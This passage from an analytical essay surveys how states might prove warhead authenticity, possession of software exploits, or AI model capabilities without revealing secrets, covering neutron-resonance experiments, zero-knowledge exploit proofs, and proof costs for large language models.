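Slow neutrons barely penetrate explosives, so the host would first have to take the warhead apart. The host would do this behind a curtain, in an area where nobody could add or remove anything, and put the pit in a marked box. The inspector would then use a Geiger counter to check that the remaining parts were not radioactive.

### The experiment with molybdenum and tungsten

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a simpler version. They replaced the mask with a stack of flat metal plates, and the imaging detector with one that records only the total number of neutrons at each energy. They had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum to represent plutonium-239 and tungsten to represent plutonium-240. The reference object was a cylinder of 90 percent molybdenum and 10 percent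 tungsten by length.

Cylinders with 50 and 90 percent tungsten failed immediately. A box with the same thickness of each metal along the beam passed when it faced the beam squarely, because a single-pixel detector cannot detect shape. When the group turned both objects by 45 and 90 degrees, the box failed. An identical cylinder passed at all three angles. Each measurement took about five minutes.

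The host has to change the plates for every angle, because otherwise the inspector could compare the readings and learn about the object's shape. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) examines the mathematics of the related problem for X-rays. Some fakes can also go undetected even when the object is turned. Two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii can give the same reading from every direction, so Engel and Danagoulian suggest also moving the object off centre by a random amount.

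They do not claim that their method is zero-knowledge. In simulations based on their data, the inspector could not tell whether the pit weighed nothing or more than a critical mass when the filter contained 1.8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. This hides the quantity well, but an unexpected resonance could still reveal that the pit contains some other material. To prevent this, the host could add samples of every element with resonances in that range to the filter, so that the inspector could not tell where a resonance came from.

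### An inspection that records two numbers

The foil and the mask protect the host even if the electronics record everything. They give less protection to the inspector, who needs to know that nobody has altered the equipment to accept a fake. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, that an inspector can X-ray or cut open. The circuit has no software and no memory for spectra. It counts neutrons only during time windows agreed by the two sides and displays the total as a row of lights.

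The group tested it with real uranium and a compact neutron generator. One energy window covered a resonance of uranium-235, and the other covered energies at which neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. The ratio of the first window's count rate to the second's falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The second window prevents the host from imitating uranium-235 with something that absorbs neutrons at all energies.

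With a masking foil in the beam, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium gave 0.482, a difference of 6 standard deviations. Two measurements of the enriched sample agreed. The result comes from the two days when the generator was stable, since on another day its output varied by more than 15 percent. The samples were close to the two extremes of enrichment, and the group has not yet tested plutonium or fakes with the wrong shape. Kowitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuit checks would not reveal tampering with the detector or the power supply.

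### Replacing the template with a neural network

Other researchers have tried to remove the need for a reference warhead. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes a neural network that recognises warheads it has not seen before. All the results come from simulation, and the method does not use resonances.

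A neutron source makes the warhead's uranium-235 split and release faster neutrons. These pass through a plastic plate, which scrambles the image, and then reach a grid of bubble detectors. The plate has 400 holes, and the host has filled 60 percent of them in a secret random pattern. The two sides together simulate many warheads and fakes, based on the host's declarations, and train a neural network to tell them apart. The fakes included a warhead with its uranium enriched to only 49 percent and one missing 4 of its 12 kilograms of enriched uranium.

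The network classifies loose pieces of uranium with the right mass and enrichment as a real warhead. Lyu and colleagues present this as evidence that the method does not depend on secret design details, but it also means that a state could submit spare uranium and keep its warheads. The method is an attribute test, since the network determines whether there is enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. That may be useful for tracking nuclear material, but it proves less than the template methods do.

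The paper reports no error rate for the network. It explains the protocol with a puzzle that works like the ball game, but does not show that the protocol's rounds catch cheating in the same way. A fake that passes the network's test with one random plate may well pass with the next. The plate also does not fully hide the total count. The network relies on fakes producing fewer neutrons, and the inspector could use the same difference to estimate how much uranium-235 is present.

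*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* combines neural networks with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. This would protect the data after measurement, but the inspector would still depend on the instrument that produced it.

### How the two families compare

Resonance methods are much better than the Princeton method at detecting the wrong isotope, but worse at hiding information. In the Princeton method, a genuine warhead produces the flat image that the inspector already expected. Resonance methods give him a spectrum or a ratio that depends on the warhead, and the design stays secret only if he does not know the details of the foil.

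When measurements are repeated with preloaded detectors, small errors can gradually build up, as the Sandia panel described. Repeating the same measurement with a foil makes the mixed reading more precise but does not separate the warhead from the foil. The risk with a foil comes from using it with different objects or angles. If a host used one foil for two warhead designs, the foil's effect would cancel out and the inspector would learn the ratio between the amounts of radiation the two designs let through.

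The resonance experiments needed electronic detectors and precise timing, unlike the bubble-detector experiment by Philippe and colleagues. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector supply several copies of the equipment. With ten copies, the host would take eight apart and the two sides would use the other two. If the inspector had rigged two of the ten, the host would leave both intact only 1 time in 45.

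The inspector still has to trust, or check, what the host puts in the beam. If the host changed the foil between the two measurements, it could fake a match, so both sides need to guard the foil. A host could also fill the foil with material that blocks nearly all the radiation, which would make all objects look alike. Engel and Danagoulian therefore want the parties to agree on a minimum count rate. Both families still need a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine.

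### Warheads after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. According to Kowitt and colleagues, the two countries reported a combined 2,893 deployed warheads in their most recent data exchange under the treaty. The treaty did not count shorter-range weapons, or the stored and retired warheads that the new methods would help verify.

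Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. None of these protocols has therefore been tried on real warheads in a treaty inspection. American and European laboratories have practised related steps, such as sealing and tracking containers, and more than 25 states are working on verification tools through the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. Vavrek and colleagues argue that weapons laboratories would have to assess any protocol before a treaty could use it, because only they can test it with realistic secret designs.

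### What a match proves

Verifying a warhead is one case of the general problem of proving a physical property of an object without revealing anything else about it. Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014) studied this problem in *Physical zero-knowledge proofs of physical properties*. Their abstract gives the examples of proving that two DNA fingerprints match or that two objects have the same design. Philippe and colleagues, in their paper on protocol design, call this work the first attempt to treat such proofs formally.

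The experiment does not give a general result for physical claims, as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson did for statements that a program can check. In a follow-up, *Secure Physical Computation Using Disposable Circuits*, Fisch, Freund and Naor note that their earlier paper offered examples and a general framework but no general theory of how to prove arbitrary physical properties. Each new physical claim may therefore need its own measurement and its own argument that nothing leaks.

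For warheads, the claim is that one object matches another in the features the instrument measures. In the neutron-resonance method, the instrument measures only the pit, so a warhead with a genuine pit and a broken detonator would pass.

Even a match of the whole warhead would not show how large its explosion would be or whether it would work, because the reference might have the same defect. Hecla and Danagoulian note that a weapon's reliability can depend on its mix of plutonium isotopes, which is part of what their method hides. A match also does not show that the owner could deliver the weapon to a target, though a nuclear power can demonstrate that separately with a missile test.

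## Engineering tests: proving possession of a software exploit

An exploit is an input that makes a program do something its makers did not intend. It is already a file, so its owner can prove things about it without the physical measurements that a warhead requires. Ami Rojkes Dombe proposed using such proofs for deterrence in a short article on the website Security Affairs. The article is undated, but Security Affairs' *Zero knowledge proof* page listed it as nine years old in February 2026, so it probably appeared in 2016 or 2017.

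Rojkes Dombe imagines a state that could destroy an opponent's power grid and wants to use that threat to protect its own grid. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the opponent that the weapon exists without revealing it. Rojkes Dombe also proposes using such proofs for defences, so that a state could show that its systems would withstand an attack without revealing the defences to hackers. The article describes no protocol, and Rojkes Dombe calls the proposal an initial idea that needs more research.

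Some of that research began soon afterwards. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced SIEVE, a programme on zero-knowledge proofs. Space Daily's *Generating Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Defense Capabilities* (2019), a copy of the announcement, gave verifying a military capability as one possible use. The work on software flaws, however, was mostly meant to help security researchers who find a flaw get the software's maker to take it seriously. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) promised that within four years researchers would have software to produce such proofs.

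### How to write an exploit as a statement

A researcher who claims a reward for an exploit often sends a video of the program doing something that should be impossible, such as launching the calculator. Videos are easy to fake. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, replaced the video with a proof. The public statement consists of a compiled program, exactly as a processor would read it, and a state that the program should never reach. The witness is an input that makes it reach that state. The proof works roughly as follows:

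1. The prover runs the program on the secret input and records the processor's state after every step, along with everything it reads from memory or writes to it.
2. One set of equations checks that each state follows from the previous one by the processor's rules.
3. The prover sorts the memory record by address, and more equations check that every read returns the value last written at that address.
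4. Further equations check that the sorted and unsorted records contain the same entries, and that the forbidden state occurred.
5. The prover shows in zero knowledge that she has a record that satisfies all the equations.

To check that the unsorted and sorted records contain the same entries, Green and colleagues subtract a random number from every entry and multiply the results for each record. For example, if the unsorted record is 8, 3, 5, the sorted one is 3, 5, 8, and the random number is 10, both products equal (−2) × (−7) × (−5) = −70. If the prover had changed the 3 to a 4 in one record, its product would be −60. Two different records can give the same product for a few choices of the random number, but this almost never happens when the number is chosen from a very large set. The prover has to commit to both records before learning the number, or she could construct a false record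 whose product matches.

The forbidden state might be a jump to a memory address that the verifier picks, because a prover who can make the processor jump there can probably make it run any code. It might also be a request that the program should never make, such as one to unlock a door or turn off a security camera.

Many programs have randomized memory layouts to make attacks harder, so an exploit that works once may fail the next time. In the programs that Green and colleagues tested, the random values had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. A prover whose exploit works for just one of these values could keep trying in private until it came up, then publish a valid proof. Green and colleagues therefore also offer a live version, in which the prover commits to her input before the verifier supplies the randomness. An exploit that works one time in ten would have a one in a thousand chance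 of passing three such sessions in a row.

### What the demonstrations achieved

DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reported the first results. Trail of Bits proved that an undisclosed exploit could open a smart lock that used the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices. The statements took up 86 MB to 1.1 GB, and a desktop computer verified them in 23 to 256 seconds. A second team, led by the company Galois, proved the existence of a memory error in GRIT, a program that converts images for the Game Boy Advance. The proof took about eight minutes.

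Both teams later published fuller results. Green and colleagues tested exercises from a public hacking game about smart locks. The Galois team's paper, *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023), covered larger programs, including OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, and the video software FFmpeg. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. All the flaws the Galois team tested were already public and fixed.

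| Program | Source | Steps proved | Time to prove | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart lock, shortest run reported | Green and colleagues | 2,392 | 22 seconds | 295 MB |
| Smart lock, longest run reported | Green and colleagues | 50,823 | 7 min 34 s | 6 GB |
| GRIT | Cuéllar and colleagues | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | Cuéllar and colleagues | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | Cuéllar and colleagues | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

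The two groups used different hardware and methods, and they proved different things. Cuéllar and colleagues showed that a secret input triggers a flaw in a program, while Green and colleagues showed that an input takes control of the program. Green and colleagues argue that their claim is harder to prove and more useful, since testing tools find many flaws but few of them lead to a serious attack. A coercer would also need to show that an input takes control of the program.

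The OpenSSL proof advanced at about 10 steps per second, while an ordinary processor runs billions. At that rate, proving an attack that takes one minute to run would take well over a century. Galois ran into this limit with flaws that let an attacker overload a system. In Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth*, the engineer James Parker estimates that verifying 10 trillion processor cycles directly would take tens or even hundreds of years. His team was working on a way to reason about many steps at once.

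These figures describe what was possible between 2021 and 2023. Programmers can now use a general zkVM instead of modeling a processor themselves. *zkPoEX*, by the pseudonymous programmer zkoranges, takes this approach for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. *Orchid Mantis* (unprovable, 2026), an experimental first version, adds a time lock that makes the exploit public at a deadline whether or not the software's maker has acted. The time lock could interest a coercer as a way to issue an ultimatum, though the target would then know how long it had to prepare.

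### When the proof software is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (*Arguzz*, 2025) tested six zkVMs with an automatic tool and found eleven bugs in three of them. Such bugs can make a system reject valid runs or, worse for a verifier, accept invalid ones. One had survived earlier audits and earned a $50,000 bounty.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes a forged withdrawal in September 2026 from Payy, a payment system, which lost about $1.9 million. Payy's developers had written their own part correctly, but the proof system underneath had a bug. The paper is mainly about compilers, which translate a program into the form that a zkVM runs. If the compiler makes a mistake, the zkVM can produce a valid proof about a program that differs from the one the developer wrote. In one example, a program that should darken an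 image returns the original pixels.

Flaws in the proof software matter more in coercion than in ordinary commerce, because a state that claims to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws may also have found one there and could use it to forge the proof. The target could ask for the same statement to be proved on two systems built by separate teams, which would make forgery harder but would not rule it out.

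### From a test program to a power grid

Exploit proofs work best for blockchain programs. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that the proof system can follow exactly the same rules as the live Ethereum network. The prover publishes the network's state before and after the attack but hides the transactions in between. A valid proof then guarantees that those transactions would work if replayed on the live network from that starting state.

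When the target is a power grid, nothing guarantees that the prover's copy of the program exactly matches the one the grid runs, and the proof applies only if it does. The grid's operator can check this better than the prover can, so if the versions match, the proof may well convince the operator. But the operator also learns which copy the prover has and, if the software isn't on sale anywhere, that it was stolen.

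A match would still leave most of the attack unproved. Neuman and Poznansky (2016) write in *Swaggering in Cyberspace* that the attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 needed months of planning, extensive reconnaissance and several teams working together. A proof about one input to one program covers only one step in such an attack. Green and colleagues leave complex operating environments to future work, and their method can't handle attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of a chip.

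### Naming the program

The more serious difficulty is that the program's name can help the target find the flaw. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) argues that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosure. It describes a case from October 2026 involving PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. Researchers had found serious flaws in PHP and were keeping them secret until a fix was ready. One of them mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, said his team found the same bugs that night with a frontier AI model.

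Bloomberg's *Crypto Token’s 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat* reports a similar case in which no hint was given. In May 2026, a researcher found a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that had gone unnoticed for more than four years. The researcher had help from an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before.

Two successes can't show how often such searches fail, and failed searches rarely make the news. But the successes do suggest that knowing a program's name helps a defender more than it did when Rojkes Dombe wrote. The coercer's position depends on how far its model is ahead of the target's. If the target can use a model about as good as the one that found the flaw, naming the program may give the flaw away. If the coercer's lead is large enough, the target could search for months and find nothing, and the proof would do less damage to the coercer's position.

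The target can also disconnect or replace the program without searching for the flaw. Green and colleagues count on this reaction when they suggest publishing a proof about old, unmaintained software to warn people to stop using it. They also say their methods do not meaningfully increase a hacker's power to blackmail. They give no detailed argument for this, but if they are right, it counts against Rojkes Dombe's proposal, which amounts to blackmail between states.

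Grid operators may be slow to respond, which would help a coercer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a research institute in Washington, ran a pilot in which models of three oil and gas companies proved in zero knowledge which of 38 known flaws were present in their networks. Each flaw remained unfixed at at least one company, and FDD traced the delays to worries about downtime. The pilot is limited evidence about real operators, who might act faster after a threat from a hostile state than they do on a routine update.

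### The price of a vaguer statement

The prover can protect the exploit by claiming less, for example that it works on one of 50 listed programs. Even then, the statement's details can leak information. Cuéllar and colleagues hid every sign that Heartbleed involved the "heartbeat" messages that computers use to check a connection, but their statement still revealed an upper limit on the number of steps and the kinds of instruction that carried the leaked data. They cut the OpenSSL proof from 25 million steps to 1.3 million by publicly running the part that did not depend on the secret input. A prover who does this has to tell the verifier which inputs don't matter to the attack.

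The table sets out three statements that a coercer might prove about a grid.

| Statement | What the target's engineers gain | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| We can trigger a memory error in one of these 50 programs | A list of 50 programs to search | Whether the error is useful to an attacker, and whether the program matters |
| We can run any code we like in this version of this program | One program to search, replace or disconnect | Whether an attacker could get from there to the breakers |
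| We can open the breakers in this simulated substation | The program, the place and the effect to guard against | Whether the real substation behaves like the simulation |

Hiding the vulnerable program in a list gives less protection against a rival that can search many programs at once. If one team can search a program in a night, it would need 50 nights to search a list of 50. A government with 50 teams, or enough computing power to run 50 copies of an AI model, could finish in one night. A longer list hides the program better, but a rival has little to fear from learning that one program in ten thousand has a flaw, because it already assumed that.

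### Giving one exploit away

Neuman and Poznansky propose a way to signal a cyber arsenal without cryptography. The challenger privately tells the target about one vulnerability the target did not know it had, and makes a demand. The target can fix that vulnerability, so the threat comes from any other exploits the challenger has. They argue that the target can be reasonably sure that the remaining exploits are at least as damaging as the one it was shown. Giving up a valuable exploit also suggests determination, and giving up a more damaging one shows that the challenger cares more about the dispute. Because the message is private, the target can give way without public humiliation.

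The argument depends on a bluff requiring a large sacrifice. A state with twenty exploits that gives one away loses a twentieth of its stock, while a state with only one loses everything. The gift is informative because of this difference, which shrinks as exploits become easier to obtain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* describes a pseudonymous researcher who, from June 2026, published more than 30 exploits for open-source software without warning its maintainers. The researcher claimed to have automated the search with AI. Not all of the exploits would worry a government, but outsiders independently confirmed at least one severe flaw among them. If one person can give away that many for free, a state that gives away one has shown very little determination.

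| | Zero-knowledge proof | Giving one exploit away |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner loses | Secrecy about which program has the flaw | The exploit, and perhaps others that use the same way in |
| What the target can check | That the exploit works on the stated copy of the program | That it works on the target's own live system |
| Evidence of further exploits | None | Some, if exploits are hard to find |
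| Evidence of determination | Very little, because the owner keeps the exploit | Some, if exploits are hard to find |

Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that the target may misread the gift. They also doubt that cyber threats can win large concessions, since the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

Commitments could make the gift much more informative. Suppose the challenger writes up 20 exploits and publishes a hash of each, the same method Anthropic uses in its ledger of hashed findings. The target picks three hashes at random, and the challenger reveals the matching write-ups, which the target can test on its own systems. If only half of the 20 exploits were real, the chance that all three picks would be real is (10 × 9 × 8)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 11 percent. The challenger has to give up three real exploits, and the target learns nothing about which programs the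 other 17 affect, so it still has to guess whether any of them could reach its power grid.

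## Engineering tests: proving what an AI model can do

An exploit proof shows that someone has one exploit. Whoever leads in AI would rather prove that their model can keep finding exploits or solve other hard problems. Cryptographers can now prove that a particular model gave particular answers to a test without revealing its weights. These proofs take so much less computation than they did in 2024 that computation is probably no longer the main obstacle. A bigger obstacle is that a rival has good reason to doubt whether the test results are strong evidence of the threat.

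### How to prove a test score

Companies publish test scores for models that nobody outside can examine, so readers have to take the scores on trust. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to attach a proof. Between a developer and a sceptical rival, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to the model's weights by publishing a hash of them.
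2. The two sides agree on the test questions and on a program that scores the answers.
3. The developer runs the model on each question as usual and records the input and the output.
4. For each run, the developer proves that weights with the published hash turn this input into this output. The weights are the witness, so they stay hidden.
5. The developer proves that all these proofs are valid and that the scoring program, applied to the outputs, gives a certain total.
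6. The developer publishes the total and the final proof.

If a developer published proofs of the individual runs without a proof of the total, readers could add up the score themselves, but they would also see every output. South and colleagues warn that a competitor could train a copycat model on the outputs, and that outsiders could use them to find weaknesses that the total conceals. For example, a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy may work much better on white and male faces than on others.

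Even the full procedure reveals what general type of network the model is. But it doesn't slow the model down, because the developer can run the test first and produce the proofs later. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove".

They tried the method on models ranging from digit recognisers to a small language model that wrote code. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that the software had handled models of up to 250,000 parameters (weights). Large language models have hundreds of billions.

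### Why some steps are cheap to prove

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies large grids of numbers, called matrices, and applies simpler functions to individual numbers between the multiplications. The multiplications take most of the computing power, but proving them takes little because checking a product is much easier than calculating it.

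Suppose a matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, multiplies the first column of *B* by 1 and the second by 10, and adds them to get 5 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 65 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 87. Multiplying *A* by these two results gives 1 × 65 + 2 × 87 = 239 and 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543. If the claim is true, combining the columns of *C* in the same way must give the same two numbers, and it does: 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543. If the prover had put 23 in place of 22, the first number would have been 249 instead of 239.

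Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the product takes about 50 million. In a zero-knowledge proof the verifier can't see the weights, so the prover carries out a similar check inside the proof, using random numbers she could not predict when she committed to the matrices. Most provers for large models use a method called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey of proof costs by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), explains that sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

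These shortcuts need exact arithmetic, because the check adds up the same products in a different order. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models round after every step, so the order can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

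Most provers therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) converted DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, which increased its size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. The proof covers the converted copy, which may answer slightly differently from the original. A coercer can accept this because it can run the copy too, and the copy's score is evidence of capability.

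Functions such as exponentials have no comparable shortcut. The usual method is to publish a table of every permitted input with its correct output, then prove that each pair the model used appears in the table. For 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows. Each use of a function needs its own lookup, and the model applies such functions an enormous number of times.

The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer of the network at a time.

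The quality of a prover's code can matter as much as the type of operation it is proving. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that no single operation dominated the computation in all of them. Wang timed proofs for only some components of DeepSeek-V3, on a workstation. The slowest was for a matrix multiplication, which took 204,138 seconds (nearly 57 hours). About 54 of those hours went into the part of the proof that concerns the weights, which the prover can reuse for later inputs.

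### What the proofs cost in 2026

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in less than 15 minutes. Xia and colleagues later ran the public version of the code on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated about 25 minutes for the whole model. The comparison is rough because they used a different type of GPU connection and a revised version of the code, but it suggests caution about figures that developers report for their own systems.

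The newest figures come from companies. In August 2026, a start-up called Attestable claimed 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers from several universities and companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

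| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time per token | Proof size | Time to check | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 0.39 s | under 200 kB | not listed | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve, 2026 | 270 million | 0.69–0.94 s | 13–18 MB | 3–5 s | Ordinary processors |
| Attestable, 2026 | 31 billion | 0.019 s | 4.6–8.3 MB | 0.16–0.65 s | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | 0.009 s | 19 MB | 17 s | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores |

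The systems differ in hardware, security level and input length, so the table shows a trend but not a ranking. Xia and colleagues measured DeepProve's proof sizes and checking times themselves, using a GPU.

Outsiders can't verify Attestable's figures because, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company has not named its proof system, published a soundness analysis, or released anything that would let others repeat the tests. FlashProve's code is public, so outsiders can test it. Its developers also wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that this verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This addresses the worry that a state skilled at finding bugs might forge a proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code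 all describe the same protocol.

A model working as an agent, which plans and acts over many steps, might use a million tokens on one hard task. At FlashProve's rate, the proof would take

1,000,000 / 110 ≈ 9,090 seconds,

or about two and a half hours on one H100. At zkLLM's rate it would take about four and a half days. Help Net Security puts the overhead at about 72 times the cost of running the model without a proof, so the run itself would need only about two minutes of one GPU's time on a busy server.

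Checking would take even longer than proving. FlashProve's published figures are for requests of 1,024 tokens, so the task would need about 977 proofs, totaling about 18 gigabytes. Checking them one after another, at 17 seconds each, would take the target more than four and a half hours.

This estimate is probably too low, because it treats the task as 977 separate short requests, while an agent refers back to what it has already read and written. When processing a token, the model can draw on an average of about 500 earlier tokens in a request of 1,024, but about 500,000 in a single sequence of a million. Proving that part of the computation would take far more work per token in the long sequence. Attestable's prover accepts at most about 16,000 tokens at a time.

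Even so, it could be feasible for a government. A test of 500 such tasks would take 100 GPUs about 13 hours at the optimistic rate, and a state with an AI lead could presumably spare many more GPUs.

For a test score, the developer should prove every part of the task. It could save more by committing to a record of the whole task and proving only the parts that the target picks at random, but one false step can be enough to fake the result. If the developer had inserted a human expert's solution into one of the 977 parts and the target checked 50, the target would find the fraud only about 5 percent of the time.

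### Proofs of training

A target may also want to know how the developer trained the model, such as how much computing power it used or whether the test questions were in the training data. Proofs about training require much more computation because at every training step the developer runs the model, works out how each weight contributed to the errors (backpropagation), and adjusts the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

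Fine-tuning is easier to prove when the developer trains only a small addition and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The VeriLoRA system can prove one such training step in two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Its developers reported that the proof took about a thousand times as long as the step itself, but Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,000 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter model.

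*zkLLMPoT* proves that a committed copy of the weights achieves a claimed result on inputs that an auditor chooses. Despite the name's reference to training, this is closer to proving a test score. The proof does not use the training history, so the computation it requires does not depend on how long training took. Xia and colleagues report 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and one 512-token input, counting only the operations that the prototype covers.

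Another drawback is that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, because the verifier has to know it (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025). A rival could use that procedure to build a similar model, which matters more to a coercer than to a company dealing with a regulator.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would keep the procedure private and work for the largest training runs. It has three main stages:

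1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the model's design, its data and its starting weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor controls hashes the messages between the machines, so the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step at random. The developer repeats it from saved weights and proves that a random sample of the results is correct and matches the hashes.

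The proof would check the arithmetic that the GPUs perform, including the rounding. It would split every number into its sign, exponent and digits, and use equations over whole numbers to check that each operation followed the rounding standard. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. The shortcut for matrix products doesn't work with rounding, so the auditor would check a sample of 4,605 entries instead. If at least 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.99<sup>4,605</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

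For a model of 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Most of the increase would come from making the GPUs give exactly the same result whenever they repeat a calculation. By contrast, they report that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying international agreements on AI*, estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times and judged the approach promising in principle but impractical for the largest models. Much of the difference seems to come from checking samples instead of every operation, so the two estimates probably don't describe the same guarantee.

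For now, Baker and colleagues' judgement stands, because nobody has built the proposed system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working version would take about 36 months, and list thirteen unsolved problems. They consider a proof of backpropagation the riskiest, and say nobody has demonstrated one for a network of even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof that accounts for the GPUs' rounding, since they also describe earlier systems that proved backpropagation for larger networks in whole-number arithmetic. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, or models like Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in the title of the paper's first version, from June 2026, that such verification "is possible", but Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges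 for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

Even if the design worked, the developer would have to let the auditor install equipment in its data centres. Parties to a treaty might accept that, but a state that wants to threaten a rival is unlikely to let the rival's engineers in.

### Trusted execution environments

Running the model in a sealed part of a chip adds much less overhead. The chip hashes the program and the weights, runs the model in private, and signs a record of the hashes, the question and the answer. The verifier checks the signature against a key that the chip's maker vouches for. Nobody has to prove the arithmetic, so the model can run at close to its normal speed. Xia and colleagues cite a system that has a trusted chip repeat random parts of a fine-tuning run. Its training overhead was 11 to 36 percent, far less than FlashProve's 72 times.

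With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier relies on mathematics and on software it can inspect. With a sealed chip, it has to trust that the maker designed the chip well and has given the signing keys to nobody else. A company that buys computing power can reasonably trust the maker, but a rival state has less reason to. If the United States ran its model on an American chip and showed China the signature, Chinese officials would have to trust that the American government had not obtained the keys or asked for a back door.

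Using an American chip would only reverse the problem. If China used one to prove something to the United States, American officials might believe the signature, but China would be loading its secret weights into hardware designed by its rival's companies. Taking sample chips apart, as Engel and Danagoulian suggested for warhead inspection equipment, would help little, because a modern AI chip has billions of parts and an inspector could easily miss a malicious change. A chip from a neutral country might help if any such country made suitable ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that only a handful of companies make this kind of hardware, and they expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years.

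The chip's owner can also attack it. According to noze, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100's security features says they are not meant to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks". In coercion, the prover keeps the chip in its own building, can use a state's laboratories to attack it, and has a strong motive to forge a signature.

Sealed chips therefore suit parties that already trust each other somewhat, or that trust the same manufacturer. They could also play a smaller role between rivals, where a signed record might persuade a target to take a claim seriously and then ask for a cryptographic proof of the most important results.

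### What a proved score leaves open

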